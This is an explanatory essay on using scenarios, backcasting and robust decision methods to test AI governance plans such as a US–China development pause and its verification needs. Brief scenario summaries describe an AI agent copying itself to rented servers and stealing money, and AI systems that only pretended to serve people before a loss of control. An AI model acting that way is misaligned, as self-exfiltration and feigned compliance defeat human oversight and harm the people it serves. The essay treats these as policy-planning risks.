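# Playing out an AI governance plan as a scenario to test whether it can reach a good ending

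## What it means to play out a policy plan

Playing out a policy plan tests a proposal before anyone adopts it. Someone writes down, in order, what would happen if governments and companies followed the plan, then checks whether the story can reach a good outcome without distorting the facts or having people act against their own interests for no reason. Cold War strategists and planners at an oil company developed the older techniques behind this method. In the last few years, a group of AI researchers has applied them to AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions that should control how companies and states build and use AI.

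One example is the proposal that the United States agree with China to pause AI development. Its supporters worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. They also worry that an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, could leave governments months or less to react. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one attempt to draft such a deal, and it acknowledges that the political will for one does not yet exist.

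Playing out a policy plan means assuming that the two governments find the political will to sign a deal, then writing what happens the month after. The writer has to decide whether the companies only stop training new models or also stop using existing ones to do research. The writer also has to decide who counts the compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, which is usually measured in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Most compute sits in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, as the essayist Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). But either side could keep some chips back for a covert project, a secret development effort that breaks the agreement, so the deal needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. The scenario therefore has to cover who builds the verification equipment,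 who lets foreign inspectors in, and who decides what happens when a guard turns one away. It also has to cover how long the deal lasts, and the precedents Alexander gives are mixed. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before the two sides let them lapse in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

Turner and Kokotajlo's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) gives an example from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that published it. The group's writers wanted a scenario in which the United States and China paused before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While drafting it, they noticed that a robust agreement would depend on verification technology, much of which did not exist. This need was not clear from the plan stated simply as "agree a pause with China". The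 writers added a crash programme for verification earlier in the plot, and the discovery also changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue now.

### The terms

Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, describes considerable confusion among futures scholars about what a scenario is, even though it is the most widely shared tool in their field. The definitions below are narrower than common usage, and the last column applies each one to the pause.

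| Term | Meaning | What someone would use it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A dated, causally connected account of one way the future could go | How a signed pause could lead, event by event, to a working one or to a collapse |
| Forecast | A statement of what will happen, with a probability | How likely the two countries are to sign by a given year |
| Scenario planning | Writing several different futures and preparing policies that cope with all or most of them | What a government should do now, when it cannot know whether China will sign |
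| Backcasting | Fixing a desired end state and working backwards to what people must do, and by when, to reach it | When work on inspection equipment has to start if inspectors need it in 2029 |
| Scenario scrutiny | The AI Futures Project's name for testing one proposal by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better | Whether a pause can lead anywhere good once China, the companies and the next president respond to it |

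Readers' most common mistake is to treat a scenario as a forecast. A scenario follows a single path, and its author seldom gives probabilities for the steps; Turner and Kokotajlo remark that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen as written. If a scenario has ten successive events, and each is 90 per cent likely given those before it, the whole sequence has about a 35 per cent chance of happening, so an author can think each step likely and still expect events to go differently.

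Scenario planning looks for a policy that works across several possible futures, while scenario scrutiny starts with a policy and looks for a believable future in which it works. In *Scenario Planning*, Peterson and colleagues (2003) describe using a few contrasting scenarios to explore the uncertain consequences of a decision. Turner and Kokotajlo see scenario planning as a way to explore possibilities and prepare for contingencies, and scenario scrutiny as a way to check and strengthen a particular plan.

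Backcasting is closer to scrutiny, since both are concerned with reaching the good ending that the plan aims for. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) gives the rationale that deliberate choices can bring about a future that present trends do not make the most likely one. A forecaster who extends those trends will therefore miss it. In principle, backcasting starts at the end and scrutiny starts from today, but Wilson and colleagues note that some backcasting studies also work forward from the present with the end in mind. Scrutiny also requires that every other actor gets to respond.

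### RAND, Shell and the oil shock

The word "scenario" came into policy work from the film industry. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, reports that Herman Kahn is usually credited with borrowing it. Kahn worked at RAND, a research organisation that began in 1946 under exclusive contract to the US Air Force. His colleagues there developed game theory and ran war games in which people played opposing generals. Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. He had little data, and he argued that refusing to think about nuclear war would lead to more deaths if one came.

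In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described a ladder of steps between a low-level crisis and all-out war, and identified the acts that would be rational at each step. If governments had reasons to climb the ladder, they could also have reasons to climb down. He conceded that the war planners on either side might not have thought this through, and might attack cities simply for that reason. This weakness in the approach remains. He also left no procedure that others could repeat, and Hughes attributes much of the success of Kahn's scenarios to his personal gifts.

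Royal Dutch/Shell turned the technique into something closer to an office routine. Wack (1985), who built the scenario system with Edward Newland, describes how this happened in *Scenarios*. From 1965 the company used a planning scheme that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would be more of the same. Longer-range studies then suggested that the oil market would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market, with the Middle East supplying whatever the rest of the world could not. Wack, then at Shell's French company, knew of Kahn's approach and tried it there. He crossed two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French rules on oil imports, and got four scenarios that were of little help. A later set of four was also of little help, because Shell's managers could find no action to take from it.

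The exercise became useful when Wack's team went through the oil-producing countries one by one and asked what each would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, and it would then do better by raising prices than by pumping more. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack writes. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to increase production to suit its customers. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income from them. The team concluded that a supply disruption was close to certain, although it could not say exactly when it would happen.

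The scenarios that the team showed to top management in September 1972 came in two families. The first contained the disruption, which the team pencilled in for 1975. In the second, somehow, there would be enough oil, as most managers at Shell assumed. One member of this second family needed some ten years of low economic growth, which no elected government would willingly accept. Another became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, because it required three extremely unlikely things at once:

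- Explorers would have to find enough new oil everywhere. Shell's own staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance taken singly. If the finds were independent, even three provinces would all succeed less than 3 per cent of the time.
- Producing countries would have to run down their reserves at the pleasure of their customers, and leave the proceeds in the bank for inflation to erode.
- With no spare capacity left, there would have to be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

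Of the early examples, this is the closest to scenario scrutiny. Shell already planned to keep drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. Wack's team described the world in which that plan would succeed, so managers could see for themselves how strange that world would have to be.

Even so, the presentation changed less than the team had hoped. Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. He came to think that a planner's real task was to change how managers pictured the world, and that a sound document was not enough to do this. He called his own 1972 set of six scenarios clumsy and thought it should have had fewer. In his second article of that year, *Shooting the Rapids*, Wack recalls telling a well-known futurist that another set of six was beautifully written and, when pressed, that it was impenetrable. Shell's 1973 scenarios treated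 the disruption as certain, and Wack compares the company to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The oil embargo came that October, two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had supposed, and convinced the managers who still doubted. Shell's scenario work owes much of its fame to this episode, but Harvard Business Review (2013) cautions that the practice was never really about predicting the future.

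The same oil shocks gave rise to backcasting. During the 1970s the energy analyst Amory Lovins described "soft energy paths", which started from an energy system he considered desirable and traced how a country could reach it. John Robinson named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982). According to Hughes, he objected that modellers who present their forecasts as objective hide how much the outcome depends on political choices not yet made. Robinson's procedure first checked that energy supply and demand would balance in the desired future, and only then worked out the social and political implications. That order suits a question about power stations better than one about a treaty between rivals, because politics determines whether the treaty can be reached at all.

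### Scenarios in AI strategy

In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the AI progress he expected. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published a much larger scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows down. *AI 2027* states in its introduction that it aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation, and it acknowledges that it shows one of many possible futures. Many people outside AI research also read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

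The group's next big scenario was "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. Unlike the previous one, it is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction" in the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of Plan A, explains the authors' rule: the United States chooses wisely because they decided it would, and every other country acts as its interests suggest, including by trying to thwart the plan. America's wisdom is thus a stipulation, meaning something the author decides rather than derives from the actors' incentives or a model.

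Readers can eventually check a forecast against events, but a policy plan needs some other test because its recommendations may be good even if nobody follows them. Kokotajlo made this point to Axios, arguing that it is still worth recommending what would be good when the audience probably won't listen.

### The central claim

Turner and Kokotajlo propose a deliberately one-sided test. If the people behind a proposal cannot write a plausible scenario in which it solves the hard problems, that is "a big red flag". If they can, the proposal has met a minimum standard but may still be a bad idea, because one plausible route to a good ending does not show how likely that route is or whether a rival plan has a better one.

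Turner and Kokotajlo compare the scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid. A firm bidding for a construction contract submits drawings, a breakdown of costs and calculations to show that the structure will stand. Submitting drawings isn't enough to win the contract, but the client can reasonably demand them from every bidder because they make unrealistic bids much easier to spot. Turner and Kokotajlo think that plans for the future of AI matter more than plans for single buildings and should meet at least this standard. Kokotajlo had a similar purpose for Plan A, which Alexander says he meant as a floor. A voter who hears a politician promise a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme can ask where the politician thinks it will lead and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's.

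The demand applies most strongly to what Turner and Kokotajlo call "grand plan" proposals, which claim to handle the whole problem. Someone who proposes a modest change to liability law can fairly reply that it was only meant to help a little. Turner and Kokotajlo think smaller policies would benefit from the exercise too, and that even a one-page scenario is better than none. The blueprint comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because an engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold using theory that builders have tested for generations, while nobody has an equally good theory of how Beijing would answer a request to inspect its data centres.

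## Testing a policy against several possible futures

A writer who plays out a single plan has to pick one answer to each open question, such as how capable AI will be when inspectors ask to enter a Chinese data centre. A team doing scenario planning considers several answers and looks for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures.

Testing a policy against several futures suits AI because the people best placed to predict it disagree so much. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival that brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. They had months to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates on AI did not converge. Scenarios can show whether this disagreement matters for a given policy, though they will not settle it. It doesn't matter if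 the policy works in every scenario, but if the policy works in only some, the team can ask forecasters how likely those are.

### How to build a set

Two teams have described their AI scenarios in enough detail for a reader to see how they were built. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates a set that the office built in 2023 and published in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finalised the text of *The future of AI* in April 2025.

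A team first chooses a decision to test and a year in which to set its scenarios. For the pause discussed earlier, it might test whether Washington should seek a treaty with China, using scenarios set in 2032. Without a decision, the team cannot tell which facts about the future matter. The British office chose 2030 but served every department at once, so it kept its scenarios broad and asked each department to work out what they would mean for its own field.

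Next, the team lists whatever could change the answer. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, each of which could plausibly redirect large investments or reshape international agreements. It then cut the list to nine that were as independent of one another as it could manage, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Several concern the technology:

- Can AI agents reliably do multi-step office tasks?
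- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone have a method of alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals) that still works when humans can no longer judge the output?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations?

The remaining four are whether America's lead over China is under a year, whether one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, whether the two governments are racing, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement.

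The think tank dropped a Chinese move on Taiwan from its list of factors because it would matter mainly through its effect on other factors, and dropped job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do. The Government Office for Science had treated jobs as part of how widely people use AI, but made them a separate factor in 2026. Both choices are defensible. Listing jobs separately helps a finance ministry, which has to know what happens to employment even if another factor causes it.

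Whether a factor is fixed or a choice depends on who is using the scenarios. A hospital manager has to take an AI treaty as given, but an American president can decide whether to pursue one. The British scenarios leave out all UK government intervention for this reason, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. The think tank's scenarios are awkward for testing whether to seek a safety agreement. The agreement is one of their nine factors, so the think tank has already decided which futures contain it and how it turns out.

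The team then separates what is nearly certain from what is uncertain. Near-certainties belong in every scenario, just as all of Shell's 1973 scenarios included the oil disruption. AI keeps improving in all five British futures, and even the lowest capability score corresponds to systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The simplest way to combine the open factors into whole futures is a two-axis grid. A team picks the two uncertainties that matter most and combines the extremes of each to get four futures. The Centre for Future Generations offers two axes, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether there is one dominant developer or many. But those axes do not capture the difference between its "Diplomacy" and "Arms race" scenarios. AI accelerates its own development in both, but rival governments cooperate only in the first. Wack's first grid at Shell was of little help for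 a similar reason.

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. A team lists the possible values of each factor, forms every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, too many to read one by one, so the Centre for Future Generations judged pairs and triples of values instead. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations. For example, the Centre ruled out an all-out US–China race in a world where AI cannot automate AI research, because it judged that governments in that world would not see AI as a top security priority. It sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. For the 2023 British set, five factors with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

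The number of possible futures grows quickly as factors are added. In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, Hua and Belfield used five factors, which gave 486 combinations, and mostly examined one factor at a time. That is manageable, but it misses how the factors interact. For example, rapid progress might be welcome if alignment is easy but alarming if it is hard. Kilian and colleagues, in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the replies, so any mistakes the experts made carry over into the four futures.

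Writing the scenarios is the last step, and it can still change the set. The Centre for Future Generations drafted its stories year by year and showed them to 20 outside experts, none of them from industry. In its first draft, the Centre assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, wary standoff was just as plausible, and the published scenario includes both endings.

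### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science scores each of its futures from 1 to 5 on six factors. Whether a high score is good depends on the factor. A 5 on labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers, while a 5 on security means that AI systems do as their operators intend and that misuse is rarer and milder.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
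|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The most useful comparisons are between futures with the same capability score, because a minister who planned only for how capable AI becomes could not tell them apart. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, firms expand output, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate the jobs and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. Consumers spend less, profits flow abroad, and Britain loses almost all the growth it expected.

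Slow Burn and Open Frontier make a similar pair. Progress slows in both, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. The office concludes that AI could do serious harm even without dramatic gains in capability. Money spent defending hospitals and power grids from cyberattack would therefore not be wasted if progress slowed. Routine office work also changes in all five futures, including those with little unemployment, which favours training that does not depend on a forecast of job losses.

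The Government Office for Science tells officials to test a policy against all five futures by asking what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what officials would need to start, stop or change today. It also suggests adding shocks, including the failure of policies that everyone expects to work. One example is a system of safety checks agreed with the leading developers, which might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose AI in every use.

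The Department of Health and Social Care's use of the method shows how easily a user can weaken it. The department kept only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed advanced AI would exist and saw the question for health as how Britain would deploy and govern it. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector to check whether the scenarios were credible. A hospital programme that relied on capable AI arriving on time could pass all three tests without being tested against Slow Burn, where public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare.

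### Five scenarios with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations gives more space in its scenarios to how governments and companies act against each other. Each scenario reaches a branch point, where a different choice or event would change what happens next.

| Scenario | How it develops | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, and small, cheap models spread | *A bright winter*: investment collapses, but people have time to adapt | *Decentralised mayhem*: users strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and cybercrime surges |
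| Big AI | A few American firms dominate with agents that still need supervision | *The agent economy*: Europe builds a competitive alternative | *Silicon blackmail*: Europe has no alternative, and the firms begin pausing services there |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals money, which frightens governments into cooperating | *Licensed utopia*: researchers learn to detect deceptive AI, and a treaty licenses developers | *Unstable pause*: alignment lags, and rivalry wears the agreement away |
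| Arms race | Washington and Beijing each run a huge state-backed project | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan, and automated systems escalate the fighting | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in a truce that neither side can fully check |
| Take-off | AI systems take over most AI research | *The cognitive revolution*: abundance, with machines leading government | *Loss of control*: the systems only pretended to serve people |

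The prospects for a pause with China often depend on verification. In Diplomacy, the two presidents agree in 2029 to stop companies releasing more capable models, which each side can check, but they don't restrict development inside the laboratories. In Arms race, China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, and Washington refuses because it could not confirm that China was complying. In the Multipolar world ending, each government knows where the other's main data centres are but suspects that there are hidden ones. Work on verification would help in all three, and the AI Futures Project reached the same conclusion from its single scenario about a pause. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 20 experts whom the Centre for Future Generations consulted included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project.

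The think tank's own lessons are more general. It expects societies to change a good deal even if AI stops improving, and it warns that power may concentrate among those who control chips, data centres and models. It wants governments to build defences against the worst misuse of open models so that they can keep the benefits. These are reasonable priorities, but a government could not use them to decide whether to license developers or sign a treaty.

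Scenarios with specific dates can also become outdated. In Plateau, AI agents still lose track of long tasks in 2026, and progress has flattened by the end of the year. But the Government Office for Science cites measurements from the testing group METR showing that, by February 2026, the best models could complete software tasks about 12 hours long roughly half the time. This measure is narrow, and progress could still stall later. A team using the set now should move Plateau's dates but keep the scenario, because a later slowdown would test the same policies.

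### When the scenarios are strategies

Some sets describe what governments might do about AI and leave out the conditions they might face. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, drew up a map of this kind in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It has four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them, perhaps for decades.
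- **US National Project.** The American government races to build superintelligence and to control AI development everywhere else.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies carry on much as they do today, with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival states hold one another back by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

The team rates each scenario low, medium or high on four dangers: losing control of AI, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting bad order such as a global dictatorship. The Halt is low on the first three and medium on the last. The National Project is high on everything except misuse. Light-Touch is high on loss of control and misuse, and medium on the other two. Threat of Sabotage is high on war, low on misuse, and medium on the other two.

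This is closer to a policy comparison than anything in the British or European sets, and its limits show what such a comparison needs. The ratings are the team's own judgement, and the team openly favours the Halt. Each strategy also gets only one rating per danger, so the ratings don't show how its risks would vary between futures. The team regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. If alignment proved easy, the National Project's "high" rating for loss of control would have to come down, though its "high" for war might not. The Halt's good ratings assume that countries have managed to put it in place. The team lists "Difficult to implement" as a drawback but doesn't factor it into the ratings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* itself calls the Halt an incomplete strategy, since it leaves open how development would resume.

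A team could turn the map into a proper test by making a table with the four strategies as rows and conditions that no government controls, such as the difficulty of alignment or the speed of progress, as columns.

### Scoring the policies

The following example and its numbers are invented. A government is choosing between a treaty with China, a licensing scheme for its own developers, and no new rules. It scores each policy from 0 to 100 in each of three possible futures. Each figure in brackets is a regret, which is the gap between the policy's score and the best score any policy achieves in the same future.

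| Policy | Fast progress | Steady progress | Plateau | Largest regret | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 80 (0) | 50 (10) | 30 (50) | 50 | 64 |
| Domestic licensing | 50 (30) | 60 (0) | 60 (20) | 30 | 54 |
| No new rules | 0 (80) | 50 (10) | 80 (0) | 80 | 26 |

No policy is best in every future, so the government needs a rule for choosing. It could pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That policy is licensing, whose largest regret is 30 points. The treaty would score 50 points below the best policy if progress stalled, and having no rules would score 80 points below it if progress were fast. Alternatively, the government could estimate how likely each future is and pick the policy with the highest average score. If fast progress has a probability of 0.6 and the other two futures 0.2 each, the treaty has the highest average by a wide margin, at 0.6 × 80 +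 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 64.

The officials agree on the futures and on every score, but they recommend different policies because they chose different rules. A team should therefore choose its rule before filling in the table, or at least report the result under more than one. Otherwise someone who already wants the treaty can pick a respectable rule that ranks it first.

Each rule has a weakness. Averaging needs probabilities, and experts disagree about them for AI. Minimising the largest regret doesn't need probabilities, so a very unlikely future can decide the outcome. Its result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the government rules out "no new rules", an option nobody was going to choose. The best score in the plateau future then falls from 80 to 60, the treaty's largest regret drops to 30, and the treaty moves up from second place to tie with licensing.

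It helps to know how far the inputs would have to move to change the answer. Suppose the government is unsure how likely fast progress is, and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two futures. On average scores, having no new rules is best if the chance of fast progress is below about 9 per cent, licensing is best from there to 40 per cent, and the treaty is best above that. An official who puts the chance at 50 per cent and one who puts it at 90 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because the treaty is best in either case. The scores can be tested in the same way. If licensing would earn less than 30 in the fast future, perhaps because a national regulator could not keep up, its largest regret would exceed 50 and the treaty would be the best choice under both rules.

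Robust decision making does this kind of search by computer. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts write a model that connects a policy and a range of uncertain conditions to an outcome. They run the policy through many combinations of conditions, often thousands, and pick out those in which it does badly. Then they look for what the failures have in common. They might find that a treaty fails whenever verification takes more than four years and one side can train a dangerous model on a small, hidden stock of chips. The analysts can then try to repair the policy and run it again. They wait until the end to estimate how likely the remaining failures are, and do so only where the estimate would affect the choice of policy.

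The approach guards against a team writing five futures and missing the one that matters. But it needs a good model. If the modeller guesses wrong about how Beijing would answer a request for inspections, all of the thousands of runs will repeat that mistake. For AI treaties, the method is likely to be most useful for questions that analysts can quantify, such as how many hidden chips a covert project would need and how long inspectors would take to notice them.

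### Choosing between a set and a single plan

A set of scenarios is the better tool when the decision-maker cannot control the biggest unknowns and must choose among several policies. Britain is roughly in this position, since it will not determine how fast American and Chinese companies advance but has to run schools and hospitals whatever happens. A set also helps in judging early moves that keep options open, such as paying for verification research before anyone has agreed to a treaty.

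Testing a policy against several futures is a poor way to find out whether a complicated plan would work at all. The treaty's 80 points in the fast future are a single number standing for a long chain of events in which China signs, inspectors get in, cheating comes to light and the next president keeps the deal. To find out whether the number should be 80 or 20, somebody has to play the treaty out step by step, as scenario scrutiny does.

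One common way a set of scenarios fails is that readers take the middle one as the forecast. Given fast progress, steady progress and a plateau, a busy reader may expect steady progress and give the other two little thought. Neither the Government Office for Science nor the Centre for Future Generations gives likelihoods for its scenarios, which avoids false precision but leaves readers to supply their own. The Government Office for Science slightly encourages readers to favour the middle case by labelling its middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, though it does offer two very different futures at that level.

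A missing future is harder to spot. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds in which people can download powerful models and large-scale misuse does not follow. It wanted to keep the set small and thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it did not consider such worlds unlikely. As a result, an official who uses the set to weigh a ban on open release will not see the case in which the ban would do the most needless damage. Anyone borrowing a set of scenarios should check that it includes a future in which their favoured policy is a mistake, and write one if it does not.

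The most common failure may be that nobody scores a policy. The think tank offers priorities. The Government Office for Science leaves the testing to departments, and it describes the health department's exercise without naming a policy that passed or failed. A department that wants to use either set of scenarios to make a decision has to list its own options, score each one in all five futures, and note which scores it trusts least.

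## Defining the good ending and working backwards from it

Anyone playing out a plan should describe the good ending as a list of conditions that a reader can check. Otherwise, two readers can finish the same scenario and disagree about whether AI went well in it. It is best to write this list before the story, while there is little temptation to adjust the conditions to fit the plot.

### Conditions a reader can check

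Four questions cover most of what the list needs:

- Who holds power? "Humanity stays in control" would be true of a world dictatorship. A reader can check whether voters can still remove their governments, and whether any company or state has an AI system that lets it overrule everyone else.
- What may the AI systems do? The ending should list the decisions that only people may make. An AI might plan a military strike, for example, but an official would have to order it.
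- What can people still reverse? "We can always switch it off" becomes checkable if each government has shut down its most capable system in a drill during the past year and the hospitals kept working.
- What risk remains? The answer needs a rough probability and a period. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every year, the total would stay below 10 per cent however long the period.

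Some AI governance researchers call a plan of this kind a "theory of victory", a phrase borrowed from military strategy. It combines an end state with a plausible strategy for reaching it, and the strategy should work across a range of futures. Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* makes "existential security" the central goal of the field. This is a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or, in the summary by the course provider BlueDot Impact, for long enough that humanity can plan its future.

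Existential security mainly concerns how much risk remains. A stable world dictatorship might keep the chance of extinction very low, but few people would call that a victory. A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post pointed out that even human extinction would count as victory for anyone who sees AIs as humanity's "mind children" and rightful successors. The commenter rejected that view, but planning could not have shown it to be wrong.

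People who favor different plans often disagree about facts. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the think tank IAPS, rates nine broad strategies for feasibility and for their effect on the main risks. It also identifies the factual questions that divide the strategies' supporters, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between states. Evidence could in principle settle those questions, but people who agreed on the answers could still want different endings.

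### Two endings that carry different values

One ending is a halt lasting decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, drafts a treaty for it. The other is a managed approach, in which development continues under supervision until someone builds superintelligence safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions proposals of this type, including one called "Chips for Peace". These proposals use many of the same measures as a halt, such as monitoring and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities, but put less weight on being able to stop development altogether. Plan A, which delays superintelligence until 2040, also takes the managed approach.

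| Question | Decades-long halt | Managed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | The American and Chinese governments, each with a veto over the body that runs the halt | An international body that decides which systems developers may build |
| What may AI systems do? | The work that existing models already do, plus approved narrow uses such as driving cars | More and more work, including most research, as developers show that each new system is safe |
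| What can people still reverse? | The halt itself, which governments can lift | Each step, until AI systems become too capable or too useful to switch off |
| What risk remains? | A covert project builds superintelligence anyway | A system passes every safety test and still has the wrong goals |

The managed ending works only if alignment can be solved in the time available. The halt doesn't depend on this, but it gives up benefits that may be very large, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the halt leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe this century and the managed approach leaves 5 per cent, but that the managed approach brings cures for common cancers 30 years sooner. A cancer patient and someone who thinks mainly about future generations could accept all of these figures and still prefer different endings.

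They might also differ over surveillance, since the halt requires governments to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Even people who agree on how likely that is could disagree about how much surveillance to accept to avoid it, because that is a value judgment.

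*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the futures that several prominent voices in AI want, and those futures have little in common. MIRI regards AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to halt it or regulate it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so he would consider a halt a bad ending even if everyone complied. The research institute DAIR wants a radical change in what technology is for and might reject both endings in the table.

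Playing out the two plans can show what people would have to give up for each ending, which is sometimes more than its supporters thought. It cannot settle which sacrifice is worth making. The author should say whose values the ending reflects, so that readers with different values can judge the plan separately from the ending.

### Robinson's six steps, applied to AI

Backcasting gives a procedure for getting from the ending back to the present. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, set one out for national environment and development problems, looking 20 to 100 years ahead. It has six steps, and here they are applied to the halt:

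1. Determine the objectives. The study might ask what has to happen for the United States and China to stop superintelligence being built before 2050.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. A goal might be that neither side trains a model above an agreed size. A constraint might be that hospitals keep the AI they already use.
3. Describe the present system and its material flows. For an energy study this means fuel and power stations. For AI it means who makes the chips, who buys them, where they run, and how many people know how to build frontier models.
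4. Specify the outside variables, which the plan has to live with. Examples are election dates and how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a given model.
5. Construct the scenario, linking the end state to the present.
6. Analyse its impacts. If the plan bankrupts several AI companies or needs more surveillance than the constraints allow, the team returns to an earlier step and tries again.

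The procedure leaves open who sets the goals in the second step. Dutch researchers in the 1990s dealt with this by bringing companies, government, scientists and public-interest groups into the exercise. Planning for an AI treaty needs something similar, because an ending written entirely by Americans may contain conditions that no Chinese government would accept. If Chinese officials won't take part, people who know their interests well can at least review the list of conditions.

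Timing is another difficulty. An energy planner can choose 2050 and count back from it, but the important deadline in an AI plan is often an event whose date nobody knows, such as the arrival of an AI that can outperform the best programmers. The safest approach is to tie each task to the event it must precede, then work out calendar dates under an early forecast and a late one.

### The missing verification technology

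The AI Futures Project's writers did a small piece of backcasting when they added a crash programme for verification to their scenario. The pause they wanted before the programming milestone depended on technology that someone had to develop first, so the plot would have been inconsistent without the programme. They called it an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

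Dates make the problem more pressing. Suppose the two governments are to sign at the end of 2029 and the equipment takes one to two years to develop. Work then has to start between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, or a year earlier if the project might slip by a year.

Those development times are an assumption, and a more ambitious kind of verification would take longer. Scher and colleagues discuss security mechanisms built into chips that would let each side check remotely what the other's chips are doing. Drawing on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others, they expect that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years.

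| Way of checking | Time needed | Latest start for a deal at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in the original example | 1–2 years (assumed) | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| On-chip mechanisms, development only | 2–5 years | End of 2024 to end of 2027 |
| On-chip mechanisms, developed and fitted to existing chips | 3–7 years | End of 2022 to end of 2026 |

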